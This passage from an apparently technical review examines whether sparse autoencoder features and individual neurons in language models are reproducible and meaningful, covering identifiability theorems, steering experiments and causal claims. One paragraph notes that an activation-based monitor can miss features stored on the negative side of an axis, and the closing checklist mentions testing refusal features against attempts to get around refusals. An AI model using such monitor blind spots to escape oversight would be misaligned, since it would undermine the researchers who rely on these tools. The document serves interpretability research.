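The L1 method penalises the sum of the feature activations, TopK keeps only the largest ones, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature. Of the three, L1 gives by far the most stable features but the worst reconstruction.

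L1 features can be stable across runs and still be inaccurate, because runs that share a bias can agree on the wrong features. In the earlier linear example with a = 0.6, every optimal run would return the sum and difference of the lamp and object positions instead of the positions themselves. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared L1 and TopK SAEs on a toy network that represents 22 known features well. With about four SAE features active at once, TopK found all 22, while L1 found 77% of them on average. The L1 penalty also made activations too small, and refitting raised them by 22.5%. This was a different network from GPT-2, so the two studies do not show which method works better on GPT-2.

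Stability depends on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. A researcher with only the descriptions might not have noticed that the network was untrained.

### Attempts to make features reproducible

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, more training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Some of the SAEs used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of activations. These are the results for the language model Gemma-2-2B.

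| Training activations | BatchTopK, same counterpart in both pairings | BatchTopK, shared | L1 penalty, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

When an SAE was trained on only 25 or 50 million activations, the network's predictions from the reconstructed activations were nearly as good as with 500 million, even though most of the SAE's features failed the strict test. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well with largely different features, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a particular feature would reappear in another SAE.

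The study varied the amount of data rather than the seed, so it does not measure how well two fully trained SAEs would agree. Its runs may have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs, and in two the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were independent. Shared starting weights can inflate agreement, as Paulo and Belrose warned about a published collection of Gemma SAEs that all used one seed.

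Gerasimov and colleagues kept the data fixed across seeds and trained for longer. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. This fits a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues, under which SAEs trained on more data converge to the same features if the best solution is unique and training approaches it. More data cannot make the best solution unique.

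Jedryszek and Crook (2026) changed the SAE training loss by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. Among features still in use after training, the share that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. In the setting that Jedryszek and Crook studied most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE of that size for comparison. The smaller denominator doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the number of shared features also rose, from at most about 330 (under 2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

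Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, which here means adding a feature's decoder vector to the activations while the model writes. A second language model judged whether the text had moved towards the concept in the feature's description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had a valid description, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did, and the 13.0% excludes the other 115. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%, so most of the apparent gain depends on leaving them out.

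Another remedy is to train many SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary this way, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This selection makes the dictionary more reproducible, but it would also keep any error shared by all the runs.

### Features and labelled concepts

Testing whether a feature is meaningful requires text whose relevant properties are known. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or fantasy. They could also control how strongly two concepts were correlated. They then scored several types of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with the metrics researchers use for simulated components.

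By these scores, most features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could identify every concept from the SAE's features almost perfectly. But the features did not correspond one to one with the concepts. A classifier's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten features, so the single best feature for "past tense" is only part of how the SAE represents tense. Classifiers trained on labels also tracked the concepts better than any single SAE feature did, except when two concepts almost always occurred together.

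Mueller and colleagues next took the feature that correlated best with each concept and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They used classifiers at the network's last layer to measure how much each concept changed. The intended concept changed as expected, but other concepts changed too. The ratio of the intended change to the total change in the other concepts averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the SAE and the network.

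A ratio of 0.25 means that the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. But that total covers seven to nine values of other concepts, so the average side effect would be about half the size of the intended effect. Some individual features had better ratios, above 1.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether features interfere with each other by steering with two at once, at several strengths. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so each feature produces its side effects on its own. A feature can therefore be active for only one concept while its decoder vector changes several concepts later in the network. Scores based on correlation cannot detect this because they depend only on when a feature is active.

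Five times the maximum is a much stronger push than the network would produce itself, and a weaker one might have been more selective. But the classifiers covered only four concepts, so the experiment did not measure changes in anything else.

### A matching direction that never becomes active

Bal's toy network provides a stricter test because its true features are known and can be switched on separately. The network compresses 32 features into eight numbers, representing 22 of the features well and dropping the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the eight numbers and counted a true feature as recovered if its similarity to some decoder vector, ignoring sign, was at least 0.90. He then presented each true feature alone and recorded whether the matching SAE feature became active.

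In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features counted as recovered, but two of the matching SAE features never became active. In a deliberately poor SAE, three of the 18 recovered features had matches that never became active. Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77% of the features that reach 0.90. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 best matches never became active, but only one of those 17 had reached 0.90.

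The toy network saves space by storing some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same axis. The two failures in the well-trained SAE occurred because it learned one decoder vector for each such axis, and its encoder responds only to the positive side. Bal's matching rule ignores signs, so it counted both features as recovered. A signed comparison would have excluded the second match, whose similarity was close to −1. Jedryszek and Crook also ignored signs when they compared decoder vectors across seeds.

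These failures affect monitoring and steering differently. A monitor that checks whether the SAE feature is active will miss the feature on the negative side. But a researcher can still produce that feature in the network's output by setting the SAE feature to a negative value.

Bal switched off each SAE feature that did become active and compared the effect on its own true feature with the effect on the others. In the well-trained SAE, the geometric similarity between an SAE feature and its true feature predicted this selectivity well, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was only 0.47 in the poor SAE, where a check was most necessary.

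Bal also applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2, using prompts he wrote for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a close match, and one of the seven matching features never became active. With so few cases, the true rate of inactive features among close matches could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. A handful of SAE features were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so anyone who searched for a single concept and accepted the closest feature could easily have mislabelled that feature.

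### Individual neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several studies in 2026 challenged this view for the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers. Each of these neurons computes one number, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the activations that pass to later layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the model's computations can be described as sparsely using these neurons as using SAE features.

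Neurons also have an advantage in uniqueness, since someone who studies them does not have to choose among dictionaries from different training runs. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons does not change what the network computes, but rotating them generally does.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated how many neurons have a single job. He treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these positive and negative halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He notes that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also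 responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

A companion article, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more specific tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neuron activations to zero at every step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related topic.

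In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. A vague but plausible-sounding description would be unlikely to do so well. The result applies to strong activations, and they say that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

A model can use a small share of its neurons on each token and still need a long explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total. Even if each neuron has a clear role, a single prediction in a large model may involve too many for a person to follow.

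Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. They found two unrelated concepts in a neuron's contribution in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron has a single function in the output even though it is active on two unrelated topics. The 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things.

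The output measure also depends on the tool used to interpret the output vectors. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which translates a direction inside the network into words by averaging the network's derivatives over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average, and that a version of the J-lens that mostly discards these positions was more reliable.

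Neurons have practical uses whether or not they are the network's true components. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if the axes within one network are fixed, another network may have different neurons. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size, but the categories their neurons represented differed between sizes. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. Interpreting every neuron in both networks could therefore give two different lists of concepts from the same pictures.

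## Arguments from a recovered component to its meaning

Suppose an autoencoder has perfectly recovered the components of a set of photographs, and coordinate 7 of its code depends only on the lamp's position. Calling that coordinate "the lamp's position" still claims more than component-wise recovery establishes. Justifying such a label for a language model's feature takes a longer argument, because the volume theorem does not apply to that feature.

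### What a component-wise code determines

Each coordinate is an invertible function of one component. A continuous invertible function on an interval either always rises or always falls, so the code lists the lamp's positions in their true order or in reverse, but the distances between them may change. If the code is the cube of the position, positions 1, 2 and 3 have the codes 1, 8 and 27, and the middle position looks much closer to the first than to the third. The average of the codes 1 and 27 is 14, which corresponds to a position of about 2.4 instead of 2.

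| Statement | Does the code settle it? |
|---|---|
| The lamp is in the same place in scenes A and B. | yes |
| In scene B the lamp is between its places in A and C. | yes |
| The lamp is further right in B than in A. | only if the coordinate's direction is known |
| The lamp moves as far from A to B as from B to C. | no |
| The lamp is at the centre of the room. | no |
| The positions of the lamp and the object are independent. | yes |
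| Their Pearson correlation is 0.8. | no |
| The effects of the lamp and the object on a pixel add up. | yes |
| The lamp's effect on a pixel is linear. | no |

These answers hold over a connected range of scenes. If the data form separate clusters, a coordinate may represent a different component in each.

The name also has to come from outside the data. Nelson and colleagues consider the order and signs of the coordinates generally impossible to determine, since nothing settles whether an object's position should run from left to right or from right to left. But one labelled pair of scenes that differ only in the lamp's position is enough to identify the lamp's coordinate and its sign, because only that coordinate changes and the direction of the change gives the sign. In a linearly mixed code, every coordinate could differ between the same two scenes. Determining the units takes more labels,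 spread across the lamp's whole range of positions.

Changing coordinate 7 and decoding the result gives a picture of the same scene with the lamp moved, provided the new combination of values is within the range of the data. The picture does not predict what would happen if someone moved the lamp. In a cell, for example, raising one transcription factor may raise a second that it activates, but changing the first factor's coordinate leaves the second's unchanged. A component-wise code can show that the two factors are dependent, but not which one affects the other.

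### Why the components may not be the ones people name

The volume criterion selects components by how their influences spread over the measured features. Other criteria can select different components from the same data. In the linear example with eight features and a = 0.6, volume maximisation returns the sum and difference of the lamp and object positions. If the two positions are independent and uniform, linear independent component analysis returns the positions themselves. Both theorems are correct, because each guarantees recovery of the components that satisfy its own assumptions, and these assumptions pick out different pairs.

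People name things for their own purposes, and a name need not correspond to one coordinate. Hues form a circle, so no single continuous coordinate can represent them all without a jump. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that a multidimensional concept occupies a subspace or requires several coordinates. A sparse autoencoder may also split one named concept into several features, sometimes at different levels of detail.

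Which components a method can separate also depends on how the data vary. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a method that learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts have changed. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. A method may also find a component that people have no word for, and giving it a familiar name would then be a mistake.

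### Why the volume theorem does not cover sparse autoencoders

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson et al.) trains SAEs with 4,096 features on 768-dimensional activations. If the SAE features are the latent components and the activation dimensions are the observed features, the diverse-influence condition requires at least 8,192 dimensions. With 768 dimensions, the condition can hold for at most 384 components. The relaxed version, which also counts the negative of every row, can hold for at most 768 components.

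The criterion also cannot distinguish one dictionary from another. The decoder's Jacobian J would be a 768-by-4,096 matrix, whose rank cannot exceed 768, so det(JᵀJ) is zero and the log volume is minus infinity for every possible dictionary.

These SAEs use only 40 features at a time, so one could compute the volume for just the active features. But the active set changes from input to input, and the theorem's proof relies on following the same components continuously across the data. A dense Jacobian with 40 columns would also need about 44 trillion rows to satisfy the condition exactly, so the influences would have to be sparse.

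The training also differs, because Nguyen and Fu's theorem requires exact reconstruction and the largest possible volume, while an ordinary SAE reconstructs inexactly and has no volume term in its loss. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, the standard TopK SAE's reconstruction error averaged about 17% of the activation's squared length.

Even if a model met every assumption, the theorem would concern only the causes of the data. Suppose we applied J-VolMax to the activations of an image classifier. The activations are a function of the picture, which is a function of the scene, so the recovered components would be properties of the scene that are still present in that layer. The classifier might never use them, since a network can carry information such as a lamp's position from layer to layer without it affecting the output.

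### Agreement across runs and agreement with the world

Nelson and colleagues show under what further conditions statistical identifiability (agreement between training runs) gives structural identifiability (agreement with the actual components) in ordinary networks.

Two runs with the same outputs agree on an inner layer only approximately, and only up to a rotation, reflection and shift. If the later layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the bound on the error is proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root falls slowly, from 0.32 for distortions of 5% to 0.14 for distortions of 1%. Linear independent component analysis can remove the remaining rotation, so that single coordinates approximately agree up to order and sign.

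Matching the true components requires further assumptions. The true components must be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly, and the true mixing function must also nearly preserve distances. The mixing function is then itself a decoder that fits the data, so if all such decoders agree, they agree with the true one. Under these assumptions, distances along a coordinate are also meaningful. The volume theorem does not guarantee this, but it allows the components to depend on one another.

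Agreement on real networks was limited. For two runs of Pythia-160M, matched representations differed on average by 21.9% of the representation's diameter after the best reordering of coordinates, 20.2% with independent component analysis, and 15.0% after the best rotation, which requires access to both runs. For two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18, the figures were 38.2%, 31.2% and 20.6%. Independent component analysis therefore gave 25% of the best rotation's improvement for Pythia-160M and 40% for ResNet-18. For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, it gave nearly 60% of that improvement at best.

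### A theorem for reproducible sparse codes

Nelson and colleagues proved that an SAE's dictionary can be stable and still allow several sparse codes. For example, a dictionary might contain two perpendicular directions of length 1 and two more of the same length between them, each about 27 degrees from one of the originals. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, and also the sum of the other two after each is multiplied by about 0.75. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the point exactly, so sparsity and accuracy don't determine which features are "really" active.

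Their positive theorem concerns two SAEs that satisfy these assumptions:

1. Both have a small reconstruction error on almost every input.
2. For any two sets of features that are active on actual inputs, combining the directions in both sets nearly preserves the length of the code. This rules out the example above, where the four directions can cancel out completely.
3. Any two features sometimes occur apart, in sufficiently varied combinations with others.
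4. Within each set of active features, the coefficients vary freely enough to fill some region instead of lying on a thin surface.

The dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs then nearly agree up to order and sign, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in the proof language Lean and found that their original fourth assumption was too weak. They replaced it with the one given here and repaired the proof.

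They also tested three changes to the standard TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. The table gives the overlap between two runs, which is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| SAE | Simulated activations | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| standard TopK | 11% | 40% |
| with negative coefficients allowed | 49% | 63% |
| with a penalty that favours assumption 2 | 49% | 53% |
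| with a more flexible encoder | nearly 100% | 38% |

The full set of changes made the codes almost perfectly reproducible on simulated data but slightly less reproducible than the standard SAE's on a real network. It also gave the lowest reconstruction error on that network. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training did not reach the optimum. They do not claim that their SAEs recover true concepts, and say that such recovery cannot be evaluated without access to those concepts.

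### When a trained network keeps the hidden variables

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study networks that predict labels instead of reconstructing data. The observations are an invertible function of hidden variables z. The probability of each label depends on a weighted sum of these variables. The number of independent combinations of z that affect the labels is n′.

If the network's last layer has at least n′ neurons and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the part of the layer that affects the output is a linear function of z. With fewer neurons, the lowest-loss solution is generally a nonlinear function of z. The layer need not keep information that doesn't affect the labels. A network that labels photographs only by the lamp's position could discard all information about the object, whereas an autoencoder would have to keep it.

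After linear recovery, each neuron may still combine several variables, and Zhou and Klindt give two ways to separate them. In one, each neuron represents a single variable, up to a positive scale factor. This requires exactly as many neurons as variables, no negative activity, and the smallest total squared activity among the best solutions. The variables must also be nonnegative and follow exponential distributions that depend on the label, with equally likely labels and equal entropy for each label. In simulations, letting the variables take negative values made the result substantially worse, while moderate departures from the assumed distributions did little harm.

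The other theorem allows more variables than neurons, which is the situation for which researchers use SAEs. It assumes that at most k variables are nonzero at once, and that the map from the variables to the combinations that affect the labels never sends two different settings this sparse to the same point. Under these assumptions, the layer's activity determines z. But working out z requires knowing the matrix that mixes the variables, and nobody knows that matrix for a real network.

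In simulations, Zhou and Klindt fitted a sparse decoder with access to the true variables, and recovery was nearly perfect at every sparsity they tried, so the information was still in the activations. When they learned a dictionary from the activations alone, as an SAE does, recovery was incomplete. MCC was about 0.86 with one active variable and fell notably with more.

Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap is that real data may not come from a true sparse process at all. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) avoids assuming that they do by studying what optimal dictionaries must look like on data of any origin. Such results can explain why an SAE learns a particular feature, but they do not establish that the feature corresponds to anything outside the SAE.

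### Claims about causes

Researchers often go further and claim that a feature controls a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| association | Does the activation differ between refused and answered prompts? | One can predict refusal from the activation. |
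| intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions. |
| counterfactual | Would the model have refused this prompt if the activation had been different? | The change would have altered this particular answer. |

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Suppose two activations a and b are always equal in the data, and the network's output is a + b. The formulas 2a and 2b would fit the data equally well, and collecting more ordinary data would not show which of the three is right. But raising a alone by 1 would raise the output by 1 under a + b, by 2 under 2a, and not at all under 2b.

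Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this argument and test whether it matters in practice on four pairs of language models and SAEs. They predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the log-probability of an answer. Predictions from the network's gradient had the right sign in 91–97% of the cases where switching off the feature had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe, fitted to how the feature and the answer vary together, had the right sign in only 17–35%, which is worse than a coin toss. This may be partly because a probe that reads only the last word's activations predicts no change when the feature is active elsewhere in the prompt.

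The gradient result shows that a causal claim does not always require an intervention. Such a claim requires information about how the output responds to changes that never occur in the data. The network's weights determine that response, so a researcher can also get this information from gradients, which are computed from the weights without editing any activations. Gradients are less reliable for large changes, so an intervention is the better test for those.

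Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which Joshi and colleagues treated as potentially causal but some researchers may use more loosely.

Their view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable seems too pessimistic for single activations. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and everything before it held fixed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims about concepts are still hard to verify, because to test what the model would have done "had it considered the request harmful", a researcher must already know which activations represent that judgement and which should stay the same.

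A successful intervention is not enough to name a feature either. Zheng and colleagues describe a household robot whose representation mixes the positions of a cup and a knife in one coordinate. Changing that coordinate moves both objects, so a test that measured only the cup would succeed even though the knife also moved. Similarly, a direction that steers a model towards refusal may also change other behaviour, and other directions may produce refusal equally well.

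### The case for useful but non-unique features

Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts among six research orientations in the field. Nanda and colleagues recommended choosing measurable tasks where success would bring a real goal closer, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, an SAE that helps to detect harmful requests is valuable even if another training run would give different features.

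Some of the evidence supports this. In tests on Pythia-160M, the SAE with the most reproducible codes scored lower than the standard TopK SAE on two measures of usefulness. Its accuracy in detecting labelled concepts was 0.906, against 0.909, and its score for removing misleading correlations from a classifier was 0.330, against 0.381. Nelson and colleagues note that the second test may favour SAEs without negative coefficients.

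In a more practical example, Nelson and colleagues applied independent component analysis to a large pretrained model's representations of cell images, then trained classifiers to recognise cells in which researchers had disrupted a gene. They tested the classifiers on experimental plates outside the training data. For the gene MTOR, the probability of ranking a disrupted sample above a normal one rose from 0.663 to 0.705. Standardising the representations and rotating them at random gave only 0.679, so the choice of axes mattered. Measuring this improvement does not require knowing the true components, but it also does not prove that the method found them.

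Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if the method has found structure that matters beyond that task. They cite probes on SAE features that fail when the data change, and call this a failure of identification. This argument is only partly convincing. If a classifier takes a weighted sum of all the code's coordinates, we can replace the code with any invertible linear mixture of it and adjust the weights to get exactly the same prediction for every input, old or new. Linear mixing therefore cannot cause such a classifier to fail on new data.

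A classifier can still fail when the components are recovered perfectly. If the lamp and the object usually move together in the training pictures, a classifier meant to detect the lamp may rely on the object's coordinate. It will then fail when they move separately, even though every coordinate represents a single component. Identifiability does make the error easier to diagnose, because a researcher can see which component the classifier used.

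Uniqueness matters more when someone acts on a single coordinate or draws a conclusion from it. A person who edits one feature needs to know what else it contains, and a scientist who reports that a cell has three hidden processes should not get a different three from the next training run. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs recovery only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), that steering needs a separate group of coordinates for the concept, and that editing a model's knowledge needs individual components.

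Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs find different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. This is true if each is supposed to list the variables that the network uses individually. But both can still describe the activations correctly, just as one can give a position on a map by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and north-west. The pragmatic view is therefore sound for claims about what a tool achieves on tested inputs, but it does not justify calling one of the tool's coordinates the model's concept of honesty.

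### Checks before calling a coordinate a concept

The necessary checks depend on the claim. Someone who says that a feature represents refusal, and that the model uses it to refuse, would need at least these:

1. **Repeat the training.** Train again with different seeds and see whether both the direction and the inputs that activate it return. If only a plane or larger subspace returns, name the subspace and not the single feature.
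2. **Compare with a baseline.** Give the same descriptions and scores to features from a network with random weights, since automatic descriptions can score well there too.
3. **Vary one thing at a time.** Use pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model should refuse but match in topic, length and tone, and other pairs that differ only in those respects. The feature should respond to the first kind of pair and not to the second.
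4. **Look for missed cases.** Collect refusals without using the feature and count how often it stays inactive. Checking only the inputs that activate it most strongly cannot reveal these cases.
5. **Change the feature in both directions.** Switch it off during refusals and raise it, within its normal range, during ordinary answers. Measure other behaviour as well, and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same size. If switching it off has no effect, the model may have another route to the same behaviour.
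6. **Test new conditions.** Repeat the checks on paraphrases, other languages and new attempts to get around refusals. An effect on one set of prompts need not carry over to another.
7. **Calibrate the scale.** Before treating twice the activation as twice the tendency to refuse, compare activations with measured refusal rates over the whole range.

For an autoencoder trained on pictures or gene readings, the first step is to check that the data have enough observed features and that the rows of the decoder's Jacobian are scattered. The next step is to intervene on the source of the data, rather than edit the network. Before calling a coordinate the activity of a particular transcription factor, a biologist would change that factor in real cells and check that the coordinate responds. Other coordinates may also respond if the factor regulates other components, so the biologist would need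 to hold those components steady or measure them separately.
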